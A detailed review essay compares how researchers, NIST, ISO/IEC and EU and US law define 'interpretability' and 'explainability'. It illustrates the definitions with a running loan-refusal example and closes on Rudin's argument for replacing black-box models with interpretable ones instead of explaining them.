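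Researchers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) repeats the 2020 complaint about this in very similar words. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain the difference between the terms but say they will use them "loosely and interchangeably", as is common in the literature.

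The emphasis on the audience has lasted better. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) finds that the terms are still used inconsistently, but cites the 2020 survey when explaining why it studies business users instead of the developers of financial models. These users often know a lot about numbers but little about AI. They seldom need to know how a neural network works inside, but they need an explanation they can use when writing a note for a supervisor or answering a regulator's question.

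## Rival definitions that merge, nest or separate the terms

Researchers who agree that an explanation needs an audience can still disagree about how interpretability and explainability are related. Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, for *Explainable AI (XAI)* and quoted three attempts to distinguish the terms, no two of which agreed. Some researchers use the terms as synonyms or treat one property as part of the other. Others apply the terms to different things, or treat interpreting and explaining as successive steps.

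### One property with two names

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller equates interpretability with explainability and defines both as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller uses "explanation" more narrowly, for one way of gaining that understanding. Another way is for the system to make decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. Ana might understand her refusal by reading model A's three rules or by listening to a clerk, and Miller would count both towards the same property.

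Miller also separates explanation from justification. A justification shows that a decision was good, but it need not describe how the system made it. A lender could justify refusing Ana by showing that people with similar debts often fail to repay, even if its network's output depended on something else.

The "cause" in this definition depends on what the observer expected. Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and calls the alternative the foil. Ana's foil is an approval. Model C's attribution scores use a different foil, because they explain why the network estimated her chance of repayment at 35 percent instead of the average 70 percent. They therefore may not answer her question.

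Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, merge the terms less openly. They define only interpretability, as a system's ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which they adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". Under this definition, any system that can explain itself is interpretable. The definition therefore depends on what counts as an explanation, and they admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

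Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to judge an explanation by its quality alone, whether it is the model itself or a post hoc account of a black box. Merging the terms in this way has the practical advantage that researchers can use the same test for both kinds of explanation. A researcher could show model A's rules to one group and model C's scores to another, then ask both groups the same questions. Someone who separates the terms might object that the questions measured a different property for each model.

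### One term inside the other

Markus and colleagues treat interpretability as one part of explainability and fidelity as the other. A model that serves as its own explanation automatically has fidelity, so only its interpretability is in doubt.

In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) treat explainability as one route to interpretability, reversing DARPA's programme, which had treated interpretable models as one route to explainability. They call an AI system interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into understandable language without affecting the system's validity. The idea comes partly from mathematical logic, where one theory can interpret another if the translation preserves every theorem. Some systems are simple enough to understand directly, some produce the translation themselves, and others need post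 hoc methods. They use "explainability" for the research that develops these post hoc methods.

Read strictly, this definition rules out the two-rule list extracted from the 11-parameter network, because the list approves Ana and the network refuses her. But Graziani and colleagues also allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. They don't limit how often an approximation may be wrong, so the list might still qualify.

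Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes two groups of researchers who both hold, in different words, that every explainable model is interpretable. The first considers interpretability a prerequisite for explainability, and the second says explainable models are interpretable by default, which Zhong presents as a reversal of the first view. The reverse would be that every interpretable model is explainable, because people can read an explanation directly from it. Zhong also attributes this claim to the first group.

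Gilpin and colleagues accept that every explainable model is interpretable, but not that every interpretable model is explainable. Markus and colleagues accept only the second claim, since a good enough post hoc explanation can make an opaque model explainable. The two claims are compatible, but anyone who accepts both must think that exactly the same models are interpretable and explainable.

### A model to interpret and an output to explain

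Another approach applies the terms to different objects, the model and its individual outputs. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) calls a model interpretable if a person can read it and analyse it in terms of its parts. This property is static, so model A has it before anyone applies for a loan. Explainability is dynamic because it concerns the reasons for a particular output, which exist only once the model has handled a case.

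By these definitions, decision trees and rule systems are both interpretable and explainable. A deep network is neither, but becomes explainable with an added explanation module. This is hard to reconcile with another of their requirements, that an explainable system give explanations "without doing any extra computation", because a tool that computes Shapley values has to run the network many times. The definition works better if the module counts as part of the system, as it also had to for the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

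Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that their usage departs from ordinary English, in which people can explain only what they understand. They accept a heat map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier as an explanation "to some extent", but describe such maps as superficial hints that are more useful for debugging.

Researchers still distinguish the terms by whether they apply to a model or to its output. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a person can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for a specific output afterwards. It applies these definitions to a system in which several modules justify their own classifications and a decision tree makes the final one. The researchers concede that the system may not be fully interpretable,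 but argue that the justifications give insight into each decision. They did not evaluate the quality of the justifications. Their definition of explainability requires only a reason or justification, so a system that gives wrong ones could still count as explainable.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, also separates the terms but argues that the same model can benefit from both. Leblanc defines interpretability as how well a given person can understand a model's decisions from the model alone, and uses explainability to refer to methods that bring out hidden information. Even a simple model doesn't show everything. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different when plotted but have almost the same regression line. Someone who sees only the line can't tell which data set it came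 from. Similarly, Model A gives a debt limit of 40 percent without showing which past loans led to it. An explanation tool could identify those loans, so it may be useful even for a list of three rules.

### First the structure, then the subject

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretation and explanation as two successive steps. A person first interprets a model by understanding or approximating how it gets from inputs to outputs, then explains it by connecting that interpretation to existing knowledge of the field. None of the earlier definitions requires a model to agree with what people know about its subject.

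Interpreting model A means following its rules, while explaining it means connecting "debts above 40 percent" to the fact that large repayments leave borrowers less money for a new loan. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was easy to interpret, but Clancey could not have explained it in this sense until he learned what the drug does to children's teeth.

Physics has many models that people can interpret but not explain. For example, astronomers use formulas to describe how densely dark matter is packed around galaxies. They understand how each parameter changes the density curve, but they can't say why the curve has that shape.

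Gambhir and colleagues also imagine a program that fits a formula to gravitational data and returns

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

where V is the potential energy of two masses M and m at a distance r, G is the gravitational constant and α is another constant. The first term is Newton's. Anyone can see that the second matters most at short distances, so the formula is easy to interpret. But a physicist of Newton's time would not have known a theory that included the second term. They would have had to decide whether the program had chosen too complicated a formula, whether to trust the model less, or whether Newton's theory was incomplete.

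Because explanation comes after interpretation, Gambhir and colleagues conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist. This conclusion depends partly on their low standard for interpretation. Observing how a model responds to different amounts of noise can be enough, and people can do that with almost any model they can run. However, they list AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, among models that are neither interpretable nor explainable. A footnote describes how knowledge of protein evolution helps explain AlphaFold's predictions, so "neither" can only mean that it is not very interpretable or explainable.

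They also say that their definitions match common usage in AI, which is doubtful. Their "explainability" resembles the epistemic interpretability of Fürnkranz and colleagues, but many researchers call a list of attribution scores an explanation without comparing it to anything known about the subject. One of the three distinctions that Saeed and Omlin quote reverses the terms, so that interpretation produces insights useful for domain knowledge and explanation shows users how a model reached its decision. NIST, the American standards agency, reverses them in a similar way.

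### Reading, telling and reading again

Zhong applies the terms to what people do with a system. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable.

An analyst at the bank interprets model C's attribution scores and writes Ana a letter, which is the explanation. Ana then interprets the letter, and she may misread it even if the analyst read the scores correctly. Because interpretation happens both before and after the explanation, it makes little sense to ask whether model C as a whole should be called "interpretable" or "explainable".

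Zhong also distinguishes reading a rule that the model uses from analyzing the model further. Suppose a forest, a model made of many decision trees, decides whether to approve Ana's application, and a program looks for changes that would get her approved. Reading the conditions at the end of a branch is interpretation of the model, searching those conditions for a suitable change is post hoc analysis, and running the changed application through the forest is interpretation of an output.

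A record of these steps can reveal what is missing. For example, it might document exactly how a program found that Ana should have missed 0.96 payments, but contain no evidence that such a change is possible. The record does not show whether an explanation is correct or whether Ana understood it. Zhong tested the framework by using it to describe existing methods and left those questions to separate studies.

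### The four loan models under seven definitions

The table applies the definitions to the four loan models from Ana's point of view. She has plenty of time but no inside access, and she wants to know why each model refused her. Some verdicts are debatable, because none of these researchers had such models in mind.

| Definition | A: three public rules | B: 5,000 public rules | C: network with attribution tool | D: three secret rules |
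|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Both | Both | Doubtful | Neither |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Both | Both | Depends on tests with people | Depends on the owner |
| Markus and colleagues | Both | Neither | Interpretable only | Neither |
| Graziani and colleagues | Both | Doubtful | Both | Both |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Both | Both | Explainable only | Explainable only |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Both | Partly both | Partly both | Neither |
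| Zhong | Both | Both | Explainable only | Explainable only |

The definitions in Atakishiyev and colleagues and in Markus and colleagues lead to opposite verdicts on Model C. Atakishiyev and colleagues apply "interpretable" to the network, which nobody can read, but the system is explainable because the tool gives reasons for its output. Markus and colleagues apply "interpretable" to the explanation, and Ana's three scores qualify because they are short and clear. But under their definition, a faithful explanation must also contain enough information to work out the output for any input. Ana's scores account for her 35 percent but can't be used to work out the next applicant's result, so the system is not explainable. Markus and colleagues do list attribution among the methods of explainable AI, so in practice they would probably say that the scores have limited fidelity.

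Graziani and colleagues' verdict on model C is less certain than their definition suggests. The definition counts systems with post hoc explanations as interpretable, but their grid of explanation methods lists feature importance as providing explainability and not interpretability. They also recommend local methods for interpretability in their text, but the grid lists none of its four local methods as providing it.

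The definitions give different results for Model D, which has short rules that Ana can't see. It passes the test of Graziani and colleagues, who ask whether a model can be translated into understandable language, because its rules are already in plain English. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple it is. For Atakishiyev and colleagues and for Zhong, it matters that the system or its owner could give Ana the rule that applied. The owner's staff can read all three rules, so for them the model would be both interpretable and explainable under every definition.

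The verdicts on model B depend on Ana's question. She needs only the rule that refused her and an assurance that no earlier rule applied. Markus and colleagues require a compact explanation, which a list of 5,000 rules is not. If a regulator asked how the whole model behaves, several of the other verdicts would also be less favourable.

### How researchers use the words

Doran and colleagues looked for differences between research communities in the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of conferences on computational linguistics, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They counted words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh" and examined which other words often appeared within 20 words of them. Cognitive scientists used such terms far more than the others did. In computational linguistics the terms often appeared near "features", "examples" and "words", and in neural network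 research near "methods", "algorithms" and "results".

Doran and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers sometimes want to know how a system works and sometimes why a particular input led to a particular output. The evidence is weak because the search matched words regardless of their meaning. "Compreh" also matches "comprehensive", and "explain" matches sentences in which researchers explain their own notation.

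To compare definitions, Graziani and colleagues drew on eight disciplines, including law, sociology and healthcare, and invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021. In the machine learning literature, they list six papers that equate "interpretable" and "explainable" and eight that distinguish them, and conclude that the distinction is more popular. They count Lipton's paper among the eight, but elsewhere in their article they cite Lipton as an example of someone who uses the words interchangeably. Moving that paper would make the count seven to seven. The eight also include Biran and Cotton, although Miller uses their definition of interpretability to equate the terms.

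Graziani and colleagues found that most of the social disciplines in their study equate "interpretability" and "explainability" for simplicity. They found a sharper conflict over "transparent". In their example, a developer who hears that a car is transparent thinks of how the pistons drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer it.

Interviews give a better idea of what individuals mean. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper gives the split between industry and academia as ten to five in one place and nine to six in another. All 15 worked with language-processing models, and the interviewers asked them to define both terms and say how they differed.

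Seven of the 15 participants said that the terms were interchangeable. But ten linked interpretability to a model's internals, so at least two did both. They may have meant that mixing up the words does little harm in conversation, even though each word suggests something different to them. Asking only whether the terms were synonyms would not have revealed this. The sample is too small to show how common either view is, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. The researchers also found that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than academics.

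Researchers who distinguish the two terms may still use them differently from one another. Leblanc notes that many papers use "interpretability" where he would use "explainability", but that the opposite does not happen. If so, a search for "interpretable" will also find a lot of work on explaining black boxes.

### When the choice of definition matters

Replacing each term with its definition can show whether a disagreement is only about words, because if it is, nothing will be left to argue about. Gambhir and colleagues describe LIME and Shapley values as interpretability tools, whereas the interview study calls them explainability methods. Both groups would run the same calculation and get the same numbers, so this disagreement is only about words. The reversed definitions also differ mostly in their labels, since both sides separate how a model works from what its results mean in context.

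The disagreement about fidelity affects what researchers test. Anyone who follows Markus and colleagues has to check an explanation against the model's outputs, including those for other applicants. The researchers who built the credibility system could call it explainable without that check. Anyone who uses Zhong's definitions has to test whether the person who received the explanation understood it.

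A requirement to match existing knowledge leads to different work again. Gambhir and colleagues think it can increase trust in the network if model C's tool ranks debts as the most important input, as loan officers would expect. This ranking is limited evidence, since a ranking by size does not show whether debts count for or against an applicant. Gambhir and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what to do with such results, because otherwise it is easy to accept the ones that confirm expectations.

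The definition can also change what researchers build. Physicists often train a network to imitate a slow simulation because the network is faster. Gambhir and colleagues say such a network needs little interpretability but must be explainable, so its developers should test it under conditions where the physics is well understood and find out where it fails. Under Atakishiyev and colleagues' definition, the developers would need to add a module that gives reasons for each prediction. A team asked for an "explainable" network could therefore do one of these jobs thoroughly when the physicists wanted the other.

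## Definitions in standards and law

A bank that has to follow a standard or a law must work out what "explainable" means from the wording alone. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), data scientists favour "interpretability", while most policy documents, including a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, use "explainability". The paper treats the two as synonyms, because "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in English. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of documents from the EU, the US and the UK, found no consensus on either term among the people who work on AI standards.

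### "How" and "why" in the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The framework's chapter on the characteristics of trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "explainable and interpretable" together but defines each word separately. Explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability concerns what a system's output means, given the purpose the system was designed for.

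According to the chapter, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Transparency here means how much information about a system is available to the people who deal with it.

For model C, the neural network with an attribution tool, explainability would cover a description of the network's layers and weights. Interpretability would cover what an estimated 35 percent chance of repayment means for Ana, which is that the bank doesn't expect her to repay. The tool's scores are hard to assign to either term, because "minus 28 for her debts" is information about both how the network reached its estimate and why.

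Many practitioners use the two words the opposite way from NIST, as the interviews with language-processing experts showed. NIST's usage differs from that of the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues only in the meaning of "interpretability". They also used "explainability" for clarifying a model's internal functions, though as something the model actively does. But they used "interpretability" for a passive property, whether the model makes sense to a person, while NIST uses it for whether the output makes sense. They would call model A's three published rules interpretable, whereas in NIST's vocabulary the rules mainly make the model explainable.

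NIST doesn't use its own definition consistently in the chapter. It warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. This is a common concern when interpretability means having a simple model, but even a very complicated network can produce an output whose meaning is obvious, such as "refuse".

### Gist and detail

The chapter refers readers to an earlier NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). Broniatowski reviewed psychological research on how people make sense of numbers and texts, and argued from it that interpreting and explaining are different mental processes.

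On this account, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. A verbatim representation keeps details, such as the exact chance of rain in each hour of a forecast, while a gist keeps only the distinction that matters for a decision. Someone planning a beach day may reduce the forecast to "essentially no chance of rain" and go. A meteorologist who can read the forecasting model's equations might recognise an approaching cold front in them and stay at home. Broniatowski connects interpretation with gists, which draw on a person's goals and values, and explanation with detailed descriptions of how an output came about.

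Broniatowski uses the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel flow, but the mechanic needs the explanation. Broniatowski concludes that an interpretable system should give no more detail than the decision requires, while explanations are mostly for technical people who want to find faults.

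Explanations and interpretations also have to meet different standards. Suppose a program sorts job applications and marks a candidate "not eligible". An explanation might be that the candidate's qualifications were, on the whole, inferior to those of reference candidates the algorithm had identified as minimally acceptable during training. This can describe the program correctly even if the program is useless to the employer. An interpretation has to relate the result to the purpose of the interviews, and a classifier that sorted people by age or race would fail that purpose however well someone described its workings.

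The research that Broniatowski cites supports distinguishing detail from gist, but it can't show which of the two should be called "interpretation". He also quotes Rudin's rival definition, in which a model is interpretable because of constraints on its form. The engine-light example also fits NIST's later questions badly. Most people who ask why the light came on would expect to hear about the fuel flow, which Broniatowski classes as an explanation, but NIST assigns "why" to interpretability.

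An intermediate draft, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), defined both terms by the user's understanding. Explainability was the user's perception of how a model works, such as what output to expect from a given input, and a mistaken perception created a risk. Interpretability was the user's ability to tell whether the model was serving its purpose and what that meant for other decisions. The draft suggested using psychological tests to measure differences in interpretation. By 2023, NIST had redefined explainability as a "representation" of mechanisms, which can exist without anyone understanding it, although NIST still advises tailoring descriptions to the user's role and knowledge.

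Some researchers use the two terms in roughly the same way as NIST. For *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each of 13 terms connected with trustworthy AI. Most papers that mentioned explainability used it to mean the ability to identify how a model makes decisions, which is close to NIST's meaning. Most that mentioned interpretability were about evaluating or improving the outputs of deep learning classifiers. Abstracts rarely have room to define terms, so this agreement may be superficial. Probasco and colleagues also note that Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse of NIST's and that some researchers treat the words as synonyms.

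In August 2026, NIST's website still carried the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), with a notice that a new version was in progress. In July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes would not affect the definitions of interpretability and explainability, though NIST may revise them for other reasons.

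### ISO's umbrella term

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has a clause headed "AI explainability" but none on interpretability. It defines a system as explainable if the system can express, in a form people can understand, which factors were important for its results. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, repeats this definition in a policy paper (ITI, 2022). Under the ISO definition, an explanation should answer the question "why" without arguing that the system's decision was the best one, whereas NIST assigns that question to interpretability.

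ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (September 2025), acknowledges a "terminological inconsistency" in the field. It adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term so that companies can use its guidance whichever word a regulation contains. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The system no longer has to express something, as the 2022 wording required, but only has to make understanding possible. Model A would therefore qualify even if its rules were only available in a public file.

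Under a draft that ISO/IEC prepared in March 2025, a model has "intrinsic interpretability" if its structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that millions of parameters don't usually count as intelligible. The draft also distinguishes two kinds of "black box". A closed box gives a program access only to its outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. Model D, with its three secret rules, is closed, and model C's network is opaque. The draft defines simulatability as the ability to apply a model's criteria *mentally*, which is stricter than Lipton's definition. The 11-parameter network would probably not meet it, since few people can do its sums without paper.

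The draft defines an explanation as a "rationale" or a "justification" that someone has expressed understandably. A rationale identifies causes that affected a decision. A justification only has to be a sufficient reason for choosing the decision, whether or not it played any part in it. Suppose model C's network refuses Ana mainly for her missed payment, and the bank tells her that people with debts above 40 percent of income are a bad risk. If that is reason enough to refuse her, it counts as an explanation under the draft. The draft uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how closely an explanation's predictions match the system's decisions, but doesn't require explanations to have it.

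The table shows how the words line up. The entry for intrinsic interpretability comes from the draft.

| What the term describes | NIST | ISO/IEC | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a person can follow the model itself | Explainability, roughly | Intrinsic interpretability | Interpretability |
| An account of how the system works | Explainability | Explainability | Explainability |
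| Why the system produced an output | Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability |
| What the output means for the user's decision | Interpretability | No separate term | No separate term |
| What information people receive about the system | Transparency | Transparency | No separate term |

### Reasons for a refused loan

Legislators have mostly written about reasons, logic and explanations rather than "interpretability" or "explainability". In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing a credit application. Broniatowski quotes a further requirement to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

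This requires an understandable account, but not an understandable model. The owner of model D could tell Ana that her debts were too high for her income without disclosing the rules. But the word "actually" rules out a justification in ISO's sense, because the lender has to name factors that really counted. This could be difficult with model C, because Ana's years in her job can have a Shapley value that counts for or against her, depending on the reference applicant. A lender would have to decide which comparison describes the factors accurately.

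The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that the person explicitly consents to and decisions that are necessary for a contract. In these two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not require the model to be understandable or the decision to be explained.

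Recital 71, in the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create obligations, so lawyers argued for years over whether this right existed. Article 15 is binding, but it refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which a company might think it could provide by disclosing a formula.

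The EU's Court of Justice rejected this reading on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her credit standing as insufficient in an automated assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement.

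The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A lender using the 11-parameter network could tell Ana that it would have approved her with debts of $17,400 instead of $18,000, without disclosing any of the network's weights. Sending her all 5,000 rules of model B would probably fail the court's test, even though they are in plain English. The two-rule list extracted from the network is short enough, but it is hard to call its rules the principles "actually applied", especially as they would have approved the loan that the network refused her.

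If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The authority or court might let the owner of model D keep some of its rules from Ana.

The judgment requires more than some definitions of explainability do. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a paper on what researchers can learn from the EU's AI legislation, calls a system explainable if it automatically produces something with "the syntactic form of an explanation". "We refused you because your score was too low" has that form. The paper also says the system should communicate its reasoning in a relevant way, which is closer to what the court requires.

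Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, which is regulated by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's guidance for organisations that use AI, *What goes into an explanation?*, takes its definition of "explanation" from the Cambridge Dictionary, as the 2020 survey did. The ICO infers from this definition that organisations should not explain every decision in the same way, because people differ in what they want to understand and in which details make it clear to them.

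### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, which in Ana's case is the bank, not Ana herself. The provider must also supply instructions for the system, including information about its accuracy and known limits.

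"Interpret" in Article 13 is close to NIST's sense of the word, because it refers to interpreting the system's output. The bank's staff must know what a 35 percent chance of repayment means and when to distrust it, but nobody needs to be able to follow the network's calculations. The article therefore requires both disclosure to the deployer and understandable outputs. Model C could comply if its instructions for use were good enough.

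Article 86 gives Ana herself the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Ana gets an understandable account of the decision, but the network itself could remain as opaque as before. For example, a bank might have to tell her that a clerk relied mainly on the network's estimate.

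The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal set no new date for Article 86, but that article depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, which the Commission also proposed postponing. When a lender has to comply therefore depends on that amendment.

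The Act might not apply to model A. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so model A would probably not count as AI if a loan officer wrote its three rules, but it might if CORELS learned them from data. Neither article requires a lender to replace model C with model A, although Rudin has proposed making interpretable models mandatory for some high-stakes decisions.

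## Whether to explain a black box or replace it

Rudin's proposal to make interpretable models mandatory depends on a sharp distinction between interpretable and explainable machine learning. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the field. The constraint might be a limit on the number of rules, or a requirement that the estimated risk of default never falls as debts rise. The right constraint varies from field to field, so Rudin thinks there can never be a single definition of interpretability. Explainable machine learning, as Rudin uses the term, keeps the black box and adds a second model to explain it.

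A lender could therefore publish model A, the three-rule list, or keep model C, the neural network, and send Ana an explanation generated by a tool. Rudin objects to keeping the network because a tool can match its outputs without describing its computation, so Ana cannot know whether the explanation describes what the network did.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity measures how often an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model computes those outputs. The two-rule list extracted from the 11-parameter network has a fidelity of 89 percent, but it is not faithful because the network contains neither rule.

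Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A program that learns to write explanations from human examples may produce very plausible ones, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

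People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who knew the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

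They hold interpretable models to the same standard, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Researchers had treated attention weights, which control how much a language network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Model A clearly meets the standard, because its published rules are the computation. One of Rudin's own examples, an image classifier, is less clear. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a bird's throat with the throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. A reader can follow the addition but can't see what made two throats count as alike, because a deep network computes the similarities.

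### A surrogate that blames the wrong input

Rudin's main example of an unfaithful explanation is an analysis of COMPAS, a secret risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. According to Rudin, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

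A made-up score shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives 9 points to anyone aged 20 and 3 points to anyone aged 30 or over, and uses no other facts. In the data, everyone in group P is 20 or 40 and everyone in group Q is 30. This formula reproduces every score:

surrogate = 15 − 0.3 × age − 3 × (1 for group Q, 0 for group P)

It gives 9 points at age 20, 3 at age 30 and 3 at age 40, so its fidelity is 100 percent. It also falsely suggests that belonging to group Q takes three points off a person's score. A straight line can't follow the sudden drop between ages 20 and 30, so the group term makes up the difference.

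Anyone who could run the score would find the mistake by changing a person's group and seeing that the result stayed the same. Outsiders can't do this with a secret model like COMPAS, and Rudin says only that it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not depend on race. The objection also doesn't apply to ProPublica's comparison of how often COMPAS wrongly rated black and white defendants as high risk, because that comparison needs no surrogate.

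Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. The formula above would be a fair description of how scores vary in the data if it were labeled this way.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin also argues that the problem goes beyond badly chosen surrogates. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, and the argument runs roughly like this:

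1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model.
2. People can understand the explanation, so the model would be interpretable and would need no separate explanation.
3. A true black box is not interpretable, so every explanation of it must be wrong somewhere.

The first premise fails if "equal" means more than giving the same outputs. Imagine a list of 5,000 rules, each of which refuses applicants whose debts fall within a narrow band. The first band runs from 40 to 40.02 percent of income, the next from 40.02 to 40.04, and so on up to 140 percent. The list approves everyone else. A single rule that refuses anyone with debts between 40 and 140 percent of income would make the same decisions, except for applicants exactly on the outer limits. With that exception, the single rule perfectly predicts the decisions of an unreadable model, but it is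 a different and much shorter program.

Whether the short rule is also faithful depends on how much detail faithfulness requires. The rule takes two comparisons where the list may take thousands, but both depend only on debts, and in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. This assumption ignores differences in how models reach their predictions, such as the number of comparisons here.

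The second premise is partly right. A lender that found the short rule could delete the other 5,000, as Rudin would advise. The short rule is interpretable, but finding it does not make the equivalent long list readable. The long list is still a black box to anyone who does not have the short rule.

Few of all possible models have a short, exact equivalent. Suppose a model approves or refuses applicants based on ten yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024 possible models. There are fewer than 2^601 explanations of up to 100 characters written with 64 symbols, so almost none of these models can have an exact explanation that short. Jacovi and Goldberg argue along similar lines that an explanation loses information and so must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. But trained models are not a random sample of the possible ones, because training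 favours patterns in the data, and some patterns are simple. A trained network may therefore have a short equivalent, but usually nobody knows whether it does.

#### Partial truths

The argument also assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. Rudin herself describes an exception, a credit model that might contain hundreds of conditions, each enough for a refusal, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The lender only has to show a refused client one condition that applies. Like a sufficient reason, that condition guarantees the refusal whatever else is in the client's credit history, so the explanation is correct even though it leaves out the rest of the model.

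An explanation of a black box can also be partial and still true. For example, the 11-parameter network would have approved Ana if her debts had been $17,400, and a similar statement can be true of a network with a million parameters. Rudin doubts that such counterfactuals are enough, because the smallest change may not be the easiest one for the applicant, and the lender doesn't know how hard each change would be for the applicant. That is a good reason to want more information, but it doesn't make the counterfactual false.

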